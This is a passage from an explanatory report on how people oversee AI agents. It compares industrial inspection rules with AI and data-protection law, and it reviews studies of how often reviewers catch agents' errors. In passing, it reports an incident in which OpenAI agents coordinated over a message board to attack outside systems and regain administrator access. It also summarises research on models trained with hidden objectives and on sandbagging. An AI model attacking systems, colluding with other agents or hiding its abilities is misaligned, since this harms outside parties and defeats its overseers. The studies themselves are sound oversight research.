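The bound applies to one fixed system on one fixed mix of tasks. A flight-control program stays the same until somebody changes it, and engineers can describe the range of inputs it will receive. But a company may change its agent's model, instructions or tools from month to month, and its users keep inventing new tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that developers build agents to be flexible across uses, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance, and that testing behaviour over many steps costs far more than testing single answers. If the billing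 agent has fixed 300 faults in monthly subscriptions, its record is weak evidence of how it will handle the first fault in an annual plan.

If, as OpenAI's own figures indicate, the same model is a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems with one harness and set of instructions than with another, a failure rate measured in the first set-up can be badly wrong for the second. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had launched separately also shared their discoveries, so their runs were not independent. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Three hundred runs that share a server may provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

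### What outside auditors need to see

Outside auditors often have the same problem as a reviewer of outputs, because a developer may let them only send questions to a model and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more access. Auditors who have a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can search for failures more efficiently, study what happens inside the model and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. They can also investigate how a problem arose if they have documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. The paper is an argument about methods, and it acknowledges that developers need to protect their models, for example by letting auditors work in secure facilities.

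Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared different levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, it learned to add chocolate to recipes because documents in its training data claimed that reward models favour this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

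The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it comes from four teams and one model, and only one team had restricted access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. The teams also differed in skill and methods.

Reviewers can also fail when they have access to more than outputs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with five models, some of which researchers had trained to hide their abilities under certain conditions. A second group queried the models, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were hiding abilities. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate for any of these methods.

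In the Hugging Face investigation, records and interviews let Wijk and colleagues reconstruct who had coordinated the attack and why other agents joined, which they could hardly have learned by querying the main model afterwards. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model, which had driven most of the attack, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

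The amount of access also changed their findings. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They returned twice, for six days in total, and later received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for use of the message board. They report that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

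Even so, they could not read most of the material. Transcripts were often millions of tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents search and summarise the records. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught a number of its errors, expect they missed others, and cannot rule out that it misled them.

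OpenAI also chose the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's own report describes agents leaving messages for each other on the package server as early as 12 May.

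## Rules that require inspection of the work as well as the product

OpenAI could choose which transcripts outside investigators received and which dates their report covered, but a nuclear plant operator can't limit its inspectors in this way. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft accept that a finished product can have a dangerous fault that inspecting the product doesn't reveal, so their rules let inspectors see some of the work that produced it.

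### Welds and other special processes

An inspector can look at, measure and X-ray a finished weld and still not know whether it will hold. X-rays can miss a thin crack that doesn't line up with the beam. Hydrogen trapped in the steel can crack it a day or more after welding. The heat may also have left the metal beside the weld brittle, and the direct way to find out is to cut out a sample and break it, which destroys the weld.

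Quality engineers call welding, heat treatment and sterilisation special processes because nobody can fully verify their results by inspecting the finished product. A bad result can pass inspection, so the manufacturer shows in advance that the process works and then controls how people carry it out.

The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applies such rules to welding. An engineer writes a procedure that specifies settings including the type of steel, the filler metal, the range of thickness and the lowest temperature at which welding may start. A welder makes a test piece by that procedure, and a laboratory cuts it into strips, bends some and pulls others until they break. If the strips pass, the company may use the procedure on real joints. Each welder also has to pass a test, and loses the qualification after six months without using that type of welding.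 The code lists essential variables, the settings that affect the strength of the joint. If the company moves one of them outside the tested range, it has to test again.

Somebody also has to watch the work, because a joint that a welder began on cold steel may look the same as a good one. An inspector with a thermometer could have caught the fault, but only before the welding started.

The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, a quality-management standard used in many industries, requires an organisation to validate a production or service process, and to revalidate it periodically, only if later monitoring or measurement cannot verify the output. The standard therefore treats process validation as a fallback for when checking the output is not enough.

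### Hold points in nuclear construction

The US Atomic Energy Commission issued 18 quality criteria for nuclear plants in 1970, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still enforces them. Engineers call the criteria Appendix B, and they cover safety-related work from design and purchasing to operation and repair. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the current text.

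Criterion IX requires qualified people and procedures for special processes, including welding, heat treating and nondestructive testing. Nondestructive testing is itself a form of inspection, such as X-ray or ultrasound examination. It belongs on the list because a clean report looks the same whether the metal is sound or the examiner missed a crack. Examiners who use ultrasound on the main pipework and vessels of US reactors therefore have to show their skill on test blocks with known flaws. An approval from someone who reviews an agent's outputs has the same weakness as a clean ultrasound report, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed an error.

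Criterion X, which covers inspection in general, requires people other than those who did the work to check that it followed the documented instructions. They must also examine the product after each operation where quality depends on doing so. If inspecting the product is "impossible or disadvantageous", someone must monitor the methods, equipment and personnel instead. If neither is enough alone, the plant must do both. The NRC's *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection* uses almost the same wording for spent fuel storage.

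The criterion also provides for hold points, where work must stop until the plant owner's designated representative has witnessed or inspected it and agreed that it can continue. On a pipe weld, a hold point might come after the first layer of metal, because later layers will cover it. The plant must mark hold points in its documents, so the welder knows where to stop and a later auditor knows which checks to look for. For the billing agent, a company could set a hold point before the first charge to a real customer's card.

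Appendix B also requires that the people who check have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems and confirm that they are fixed. They must report to a level of management that keeps them sufficiently independent of cost and schedule. The engineer whose manager wants the billing complaint closed before month-end would not have this protection.

Under the criteria, an inspection record must identify the inspector, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable and what anyone did about deficiencies, so a signature alone is not enough. An auditor can compare these details with the facts, though a person can still record an observation that never took place. According to the NRC's inspection manual, the agency's inspectors check a plant's quality programme by interviewing staff and examining procedures and records. The NRC also publishes cases in which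 companies failed to meet the requirements. One entry in *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)*, from June 2024, concerns the control of special processes at ASCO, a supplier in South Carolina.

In *The N-stamp*, Devanney objects that the nuclear industry's quality stamp, which ASME awards, certifies a supplier's quality programme and not its product. He says buyers trusted the stamp on reactor modules whose defects emerged only at the construction site. He prefers the practice in shipbuilding, where insurers require an independent inspection service to redo most of the main design calculations, sign off every drawing and witness every test, for about 2 per cent of the ship's price. The shipowner's own inspectors also walk the yard and can reject a component. Devanney makes this comparison as a campaigner for a similar scheme in nuclear power, but he identifies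 a real hazard in process rules, that an approved description of the work can replace inspection of the work itself.

The other complaint is about cost. Devanney's *The Introduction of Formal QA to Nuclear Power* quotes a 1974 article in the magazine *Power Engineering* arguing that the criteria put no upper limit on what a regulator can demand. For example, the rule on measuring instruments requires calibration "at specified periods" but doesn't set the periods.

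In July 2026, the NRC announced a proposed rule that would let licence holders choose an alternative quality framework, Appendix T (NRC, 2026). According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Appendix T would set performance-based criteria and grade them by each component's importance to safety. It would also let the agency drop oversight of suppliers where appropriate. Appendix B would remain for applicants that do not choose the new framework.

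### Medical devices since February 2026

Many medical devices reach the hospital in a heat-sealed pouch that keeps them sterile. A technician can test a seal by pulling it apart, but the pouch is then unusable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to have its own wording of the rule for such cases, which required manufacturers to validate a process with a high degree of assurance if inspection and testing could not fully verify its result.

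On 2 February 2026, a revised rule replaced that text. The new rule incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for medical devices, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). According to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026), the old rule spelled out its requirements directly, while the new one relies on the standard plus a small set of FDA provisions.

ISO 13485 is broader than the old FDA wording in that it requires a manufacturer to validate a process whenever later measurement does not verify the output, even if it could. A company that chooses not to test its products must therefore show that the process works. No comparable general rule applies to a company that lets an agent's outputs through unread.

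To validate a sealing machine, engineers confirm that it is correctly installed and calibrated. They then find the range of temperature, pressure and time that gives good seals, and make pouches at the edges and middle of that range. Finally, they run the machine under ordinary production conditions, often over several batches, to show that it gives the same result each time. During production, staff monitor the settings, and the company decides in advance which changes will require a new validation.

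FDA investigators see the validation records and the production settings. The revised rule also lets them see the company's internal audits, supplier audits and management review minutes, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The old rule largely kept these out of routine inspections so that companies would be candid in them. Investigators will learn more, but companies may write their audits with the investigator in mind.

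### How regulators approve the software in aircraft

Aviation software is a closer comparison for agents than welds or pouches, since many agents write code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the US aviation standards body RTCA, as a way to show that the software in an aircraft or its equipment meets safety rules.

Before anyone writes the software, engineers work out the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

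| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show, such as that the design satisfies the requirements or that the tests cover them. In an independent check, someone other than the author, or in some cases a tool, does the verifying.

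Many objectives concern intermediate work. Developers write high-level requirements, break them into detailed ones, write code for these and test it. They must be able to trace each requirement forward to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing backwards can expose code that nobody asked for. In the billing case, a reviewer would find no requirement for the code that discards any second invoice within a month.

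The tests must also cover the code's structure. At Level A, they must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. If tests written from the requirements leave some code unexercised, the developers must find out whether a test or requirement is missing, or whether the code should not be there.

The FAA has usually reviewed this work in four stages:

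1. **Planning.** The regulator sees the proposed software level, the development plans and the coding standards, and can object before work begins.
2. **Development.** When roughly half the requirements, design and code exist, reviewers pick samples and follow them from requirement to code. They also read the developer's own review records and problem reports.
3. **Verification.** When roughly half the test material exists, they sample test cases, results and the analysis of which code the tests reached.
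4. **Final review.** They see a list that identifies the exact version of the software, and a summary of how the developer met the plan, where it departed from it and which problems remain open.

The developer routinely submits only a few of these documents, chiefly the plan, the version list and the final summary, and keeps the rest available for inspection. The FAA may visit, review documents remotely or delegate the review to engineers it has approved, some of whom work for the manufacturer. Reviewers sample the work while the developer can still change it easily, but regulators do not watch the programming itself.

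DO-178C does not translate a level into a failure rate. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, and nobody has shown that meeting the 71 objectives guarantees that rate. The standard ensures only that people have looked for mistakes at every stage.

### Inspectors with an office at the plant

A hold-point inspector usually works for the plant's owner or its contractors. The NRC also has its own resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time. Each plant typically has two (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, CNN).

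Federal regulations require a nuclear plant to let NRC inspectors examine its records, premises and activities. The plant must give resident inspectors rent-free office space where others cannot see or overhear them, and the same immediate access as regular employees once they have met the security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to, so inspectors can see the work as people ordinarily do it.

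Resident inspectors walk through the plant, sit in on control-room handovers, watch tests and maintenance, and read the plant's own reports of problems. They check samples of the work rather than approving each job, and the company remains responsible for safety. Specialists also visit. The NRC carried out roughly 4,500 hours of inspection at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland in 2018, according to The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*.

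An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety findings. This is one employee's account, with no figure for how often it happens. An internal document that CNN saw proposes cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, though officials say the cut would not affect resident inspectors. Proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies resemble the resident programme, but federal law backs the NRC's access.

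### What the law asks of people who oversee AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the legal tests for human oversight of AI. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

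- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Other articles require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and require the system to log events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

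The Act requires that the overseer be competent and able to stop the system. The overseer must be able to monitor its operation as well as its output, but the Act does not specify how much of an agent's work the overseer must be able to see. A dashboard that shows whether the agent is running might be enough, or the overseer might need to see each tool call.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for safety components in regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys on the original proposal, notes that the Commission's timing changes did not alter the content of Articles 9 to 15.

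The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot get around this by having an employee click through each decision. The guidelines require oversight to be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture", and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data, meaning the facts of the case, but the guidelines do not require them to see how the system reached its result.

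The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. A formal human decision at the end does not change this if the score has in practice already determined the outcome.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of this right. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not specify what the person involved must see or know, or what power they must have, though ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. It allows more solely automated decisions than before, except where they rely on sensitive data such as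 health records. As a safeguard, people affected by these decisions can make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's privacy regulator has set a more exact test for human review. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business avoids this category if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. The rules don't require the reviewer to see how the system worked.

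### The two sets of rules side by side

| Rule | Sight of the work | Competence | Power to change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix B | Required where inspecting the product is not enough | Qualified people for special processes, including testing | Work waits at a hold point for consent |
| ISO 9001 and ISO 13485 | Validation of processes that later checks cannot verify | Required of people who do the work | The organisation must control output that fails |
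| DO-178C | Samples of plans, code and tests during development | Left largely to the developer and regulator | The regulator can withhold approval |
| NRC resident inspectors | Plant, people and records, without warning | The NRC trains and qualifies them | The NRC can order changes or a shutdown |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Ability to monitor operation; extent left open | Required | Override, reverse or halt |
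| EU data-protection guidelines | Facts of the case, not the system's steps | Required | Change the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified for the reviewer; the person affected can contest |
| California rules | Output and other relevant information | Must be able to interpret the output | Make or change the decision |

Data-protection rules differ partly because their purpose is to protect one person from one decision, and the facts of the case can be a good check on that decision. A loan officer who sees an applicant's income and debts can judge a refusal without knowing how the software arrived at it. But those facts would not reveal an agent's side effects, such as sending the applicant's bank statements to an outside service.

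The industrial rules also require evidence that inspectors and their methods can find faults. An ultrasound examiner must detect known flaws before anyone relies on a clean report, and instruments need regular calibration. None of the four AI and data rules requires a reviewer to pass such a test. Article 14 comes closest, since it mentions training and over-reliance.

US states are adopting weaker versions of the same idea. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, discusses the human review obligations in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana's frameworks for government use of AI. He argues that such policies tend to check whether a person could technically intervene, and overlook whether working conditions allow real scrutiny. An agency that measures only speed may reward officials for agreeing with the system. One of his remedies is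 to test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to the system. This would be similar to the examiner's test blocks, and an organisation could do it by slipping known errors into the queue.

### Agents do not follow a fixed procedure

A welding procedure doesn't change from day to day, so a test piece made on Monday is evidence about Friday's joints. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so two runs of the billing task may open different files and query different tables, and no engineer can write down the correct sequence beforehand. On this view, process rules from factories don't transfer to agents, and a supervisor should judge the result instead.

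This is a strong objection to qualifying an agent in advance. A company could treat the model, harness, instructions and permissions as essential variables and retest the agent whenever it changes one. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggest that the harness and instructions belong on that list. But even with all four fixed, the agent's steps would vary, and it might meet a kind of task that the tests did not include.

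If a successful test is less predictive of an agent's next run, the supervisor has more reason to watch that run. Watching is also harder, because an inspector can compare the temperature of the steel with a written minimum, while a person reading an agent's trace has no written sequence to compare it with and has to judge whether an unexpected step was clever, careless or forbidden.

Programmers don't follow a fixed procedure either, but aviation regulators found a way to inspect their work. DO-178C lets developers decide what code to write, but they must produce requirements, designs and tests that another person can examine along the way. A company could ask the same of an agent. Before editing anything, the billing agent might have to state what it believes is causing the double charge, and afterwards link each changed line to that cause. An engineer could then find the mistake about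 add-ons by reading one paragraph of explanation. This works only if the explanation accurately describes what the agent did.

Hold points don't need a fixed sequence either, because a company can attach them to kinds of action. The stop-and-ask conditions that Baum and colleagues propose work this way. But an instruction to wait works only if the agent obeys it, so it would be safer to withhold the payment credentials and block the network route until the inspector releases the hold.

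Under current NRC rules, a plant may need the agency's approval before it adopts a better computer model for its safety analysis. Power Magazine reports that the July 2026 proposal would let plants make some of these changes without prior approval if they use an approved programme for verifying and validating models. The agency would review how a company establishes that its models are credible instead of reviewing each model. A regulator could do the same for companies that update their AI agents every month. Devanney's objection to the N-stamp would then apply, because approving a company's programme provides no direct evidence about a particular run.

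Inspecting every run as closely as a reactor weld would also take more time than most of the work justifies. An agent may fix the billing fault in minutes, while an engineer who must approve three stages may take until the next day. The industrial rules avoid this by matching their requirements to the safety risk. Appendix B ties the degree of control to a component's importance to safety, and DO-178C sets no objectives for software that cannot affect safety.

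Grading agents is harder than grading software for aircraft, because the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access as well as on its task. The agents that tried to get online in May had a spreadsheet task, and the billing agent was making a thirty-line fix. A company that classified the billing work by the size of the code change would require little inspection, even though the agent had access to every customer's name, address and card payments.

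## Whether people find errors when they see an agent's steps

The rules on human oversight of AI don't require reviewers to prove that they can find faults, as ultrasound examiners at reactors must, but researchers have begun to run small tests of this ability. They give people an agent's work, some of it wrong, with some view of how the agent did it, and count the errors they find.

### Watching a system that is usually right

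Psychologists studied a similar job long before AI agents existed. In process plants, automatic controllers took over the work of human operators, who then had to watch the controller and step in when it failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including noticing when the automation has gone wrong.

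Boredom makes it difficult to find errors in an agent's steps. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A classic way to force operators to pay attention is to make them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an engineer who had to tick every entry in an agent's trace could do so without noticing what the entries contained.

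Operators also struggle because companies install automatic controllers to make decisions faster than a person can and take more into account. The operator can't check each decision as the controller makes it, and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If operators must check the details, she wrote, the computer has to use methods they understand and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. By that standard, an agent that produces four hundred trace entries in a few minutes works too fast for the engineer watching it.

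Bainbridge argued from other people's findings, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the problem experimentally in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993). Participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people in both conditions detected failures very efficiently.

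People's tendency to check a system less when it has usually been right is called automation complacency. The participants could recognise the failures, since they caught them when they had nothing else to do. When they had other tasks, they probably missed the failures because they focused on those tasks once the system seemed predictable.

In a later review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also discuss automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. This bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. But watching gauges is different from reading pages of text about what an agent did, so these findings don't show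 how well people review traces.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies. The agent's trace shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

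The researchers first watched participants use the unmodified agent to run three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

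Another task was to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts failed, usually because the agent did not scroll down to the relevant recipes. The agent failed only one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart, but in that case the log was wrong.

Some participants noticed problems but accepted them. One saw that the agent had missed a recipe but decided that five were probably enough. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and chose to trust it anyway. Participants also found the trace repetitive and hard to return to. Eight of the 12 wanted to do other work while the agent ran, the situation in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants became complacent.

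The researchers then designed three shorter displays and asked participants to judge finished answers. The full trace remained available beside each display.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers that participants caught | Average time spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4.9 minutes |
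| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent made | 15 of 23 (65%) | 9.0 minutes |

Participants caught the most errors with the specification, which focused on whether the answer met the request, and the fewest with the flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process. But each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the errors were to find. Participants also spent longer with the specification and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart. They may have done better partly because the display led them to check more.

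The specification could also show what the agent had not done. One participant praised it for showing what the agent seemed unable to find, and said the other displays made the result seem more certain than it was. A flowchart of completed actions has no obvious place to show, for example, a price the agent never found.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six participants in the display study accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One said the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another thought they might have followed a similar process themselves.

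Comparing the agent's steps with what you would have done is a sensible way to find a missing step. One participant realised that the agent had never opened a review to check whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. This comparison works less well when the agent takes the right step but does it badly. In the aquarium task, an agent that guesses one price still appears to follow the right plan, which is to look up the prices, multiply them and compare the totals.

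The billing agent has this problem too, because it goes through the same broad steps in the good run and in the run that discards legitimate invoices. A summary of those steps can't help the engineer tell the runs apart, although it may make the engineer more confident.

The presence of evidence also persuaded participants. One accepted a wrong answer because it had support for every criterion they could think of. Another objected that citations led them to the sources the agent had used, when other sources might disagree. Screenshots that the agent chose can confirm that it read a page, but not that the page was the right one to read.

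Hiding the process didn't solve the problem, because participants felt lost without it. Eight of the 12 participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and on average they put the full trace first. But the group of 12 as a whole liked it least.

### A better display that made people more confident in wrong answers

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

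Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. The study's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The difference came from two correct answers that people using the ordinary trace rejected.

When participants found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it. This effect is medium-sized, but its confidence interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it. This effect is larger, though its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

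The green ticks on the checklist may explain the added confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A reviewer could easily mistake that tick for the result of an independent check.

Participants could also browse the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use, so reviewers at work might catch fewer errors than these participants did.

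### Programmers who were sure the code was right

In the Microsoft studies, people sometimes had to find an answer on the web to check the agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave reviewers everything they needed. In the experiment, 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit every line the agent wrote, run the code on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The experiment therefore tests how well people use access, not what happens when they lack it.

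The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant had two tasks with correct code, two with a defect that made the automated checks fail, and two with a silent defect, which passes the visible checks and shows only on closer inspection. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). The researchers traced how far each attempt got. People relied on the automated checks alone in only six attempts, so most did look further.

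| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. Attempts failed most often at an early stage, when people ran checks that could not have revealed the problem. In 23 attempts they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

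One task asked for code to total a gym-style business's approved charges, refunds and cancellations for each member. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants caught it. In another task, the code merged overlapping class times but also wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 caught the error. The 39 per cent is an average over six defects, so a different selection could have given a very different figure.

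Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts (79 per cent) in which they missed it. A company would therefore learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

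Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent fixing the code, so it doesn't show that spending longer makes people find more defects. People who resolved defects also spent a larger share of their time without typing, about 62 per cent compared with 43. They may have been reading or thinking, but the logs can't show which.

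Beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came right after a task whose checks had failed, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. The pattern fits the 1993 experiment, in which people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. A reviewer who has just caught the billing agent in an obvious mistake may examine its next change closely, then relax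 after a correct one.

### Taking part in every step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that people should take part while the agent works instead of reviewing its finished work. They built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula and the cells it affects, and can ask a question, correct that step or try another branch.

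PISTA also gives the user less to review. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user reviews that formula and an explanation instead of 500 highlighted values. Similarly, an agent that had to explain its fix before editing the code would give the billing engineer something short to review.

The researchers compared PISTA with a stripped-down version that changed the spreadsheet in one go and then summarised what it had done. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used each version for one financial task. The researchers report that participants using PISTA found errors they would have missed if they had reviewed the work only afterwards.

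The paper's measurements give this claim only weak support. Participants met 53 per cent of the task requirements with PISTA and 50 per cent without it. They detected an average of 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, a difference of about six issues across 16 sessions. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the counts include issues that the software pointed out.

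The evidence that seeing PISTA's steps helped people find errors comes largely from what participants said. Several thought they would have overlooked a problem without its prompts. They may be right, but the study cannot show what they would have found otherwise. PISTA also asked users about requirements before starting, explained its decisions and made corrections easier, so the study cannot isolate the effect of seeing the steps.

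There is better evidence that taking part helped people understand the work. When participants explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 without it, a statistically significant difference. That understanding could help someone who has to repair the spreadsheet later. Corrections were also shorter with PISTA, at about 13 words instead of 28, because users did not have to restate the whole task.

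Participants also trusted PISTA more, although they completed about the same share of the work correctly. One said they felt less need to check thoroughly because of this trust. Sabouri and colleagues see trust that grows through participation as better calibrated. But if more trust leads to less checking, an agent that involves its user at every step could eventually make that user complacent too. One-hour sessions are too short to show whether this would happen.

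### Losing the skill to review

If skilled programmers find more defects, it matters whether working with agents erodes that skill. Bainbridge had a similar concern about process plants. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a controller may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

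Knowledge also fades, and people develop it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

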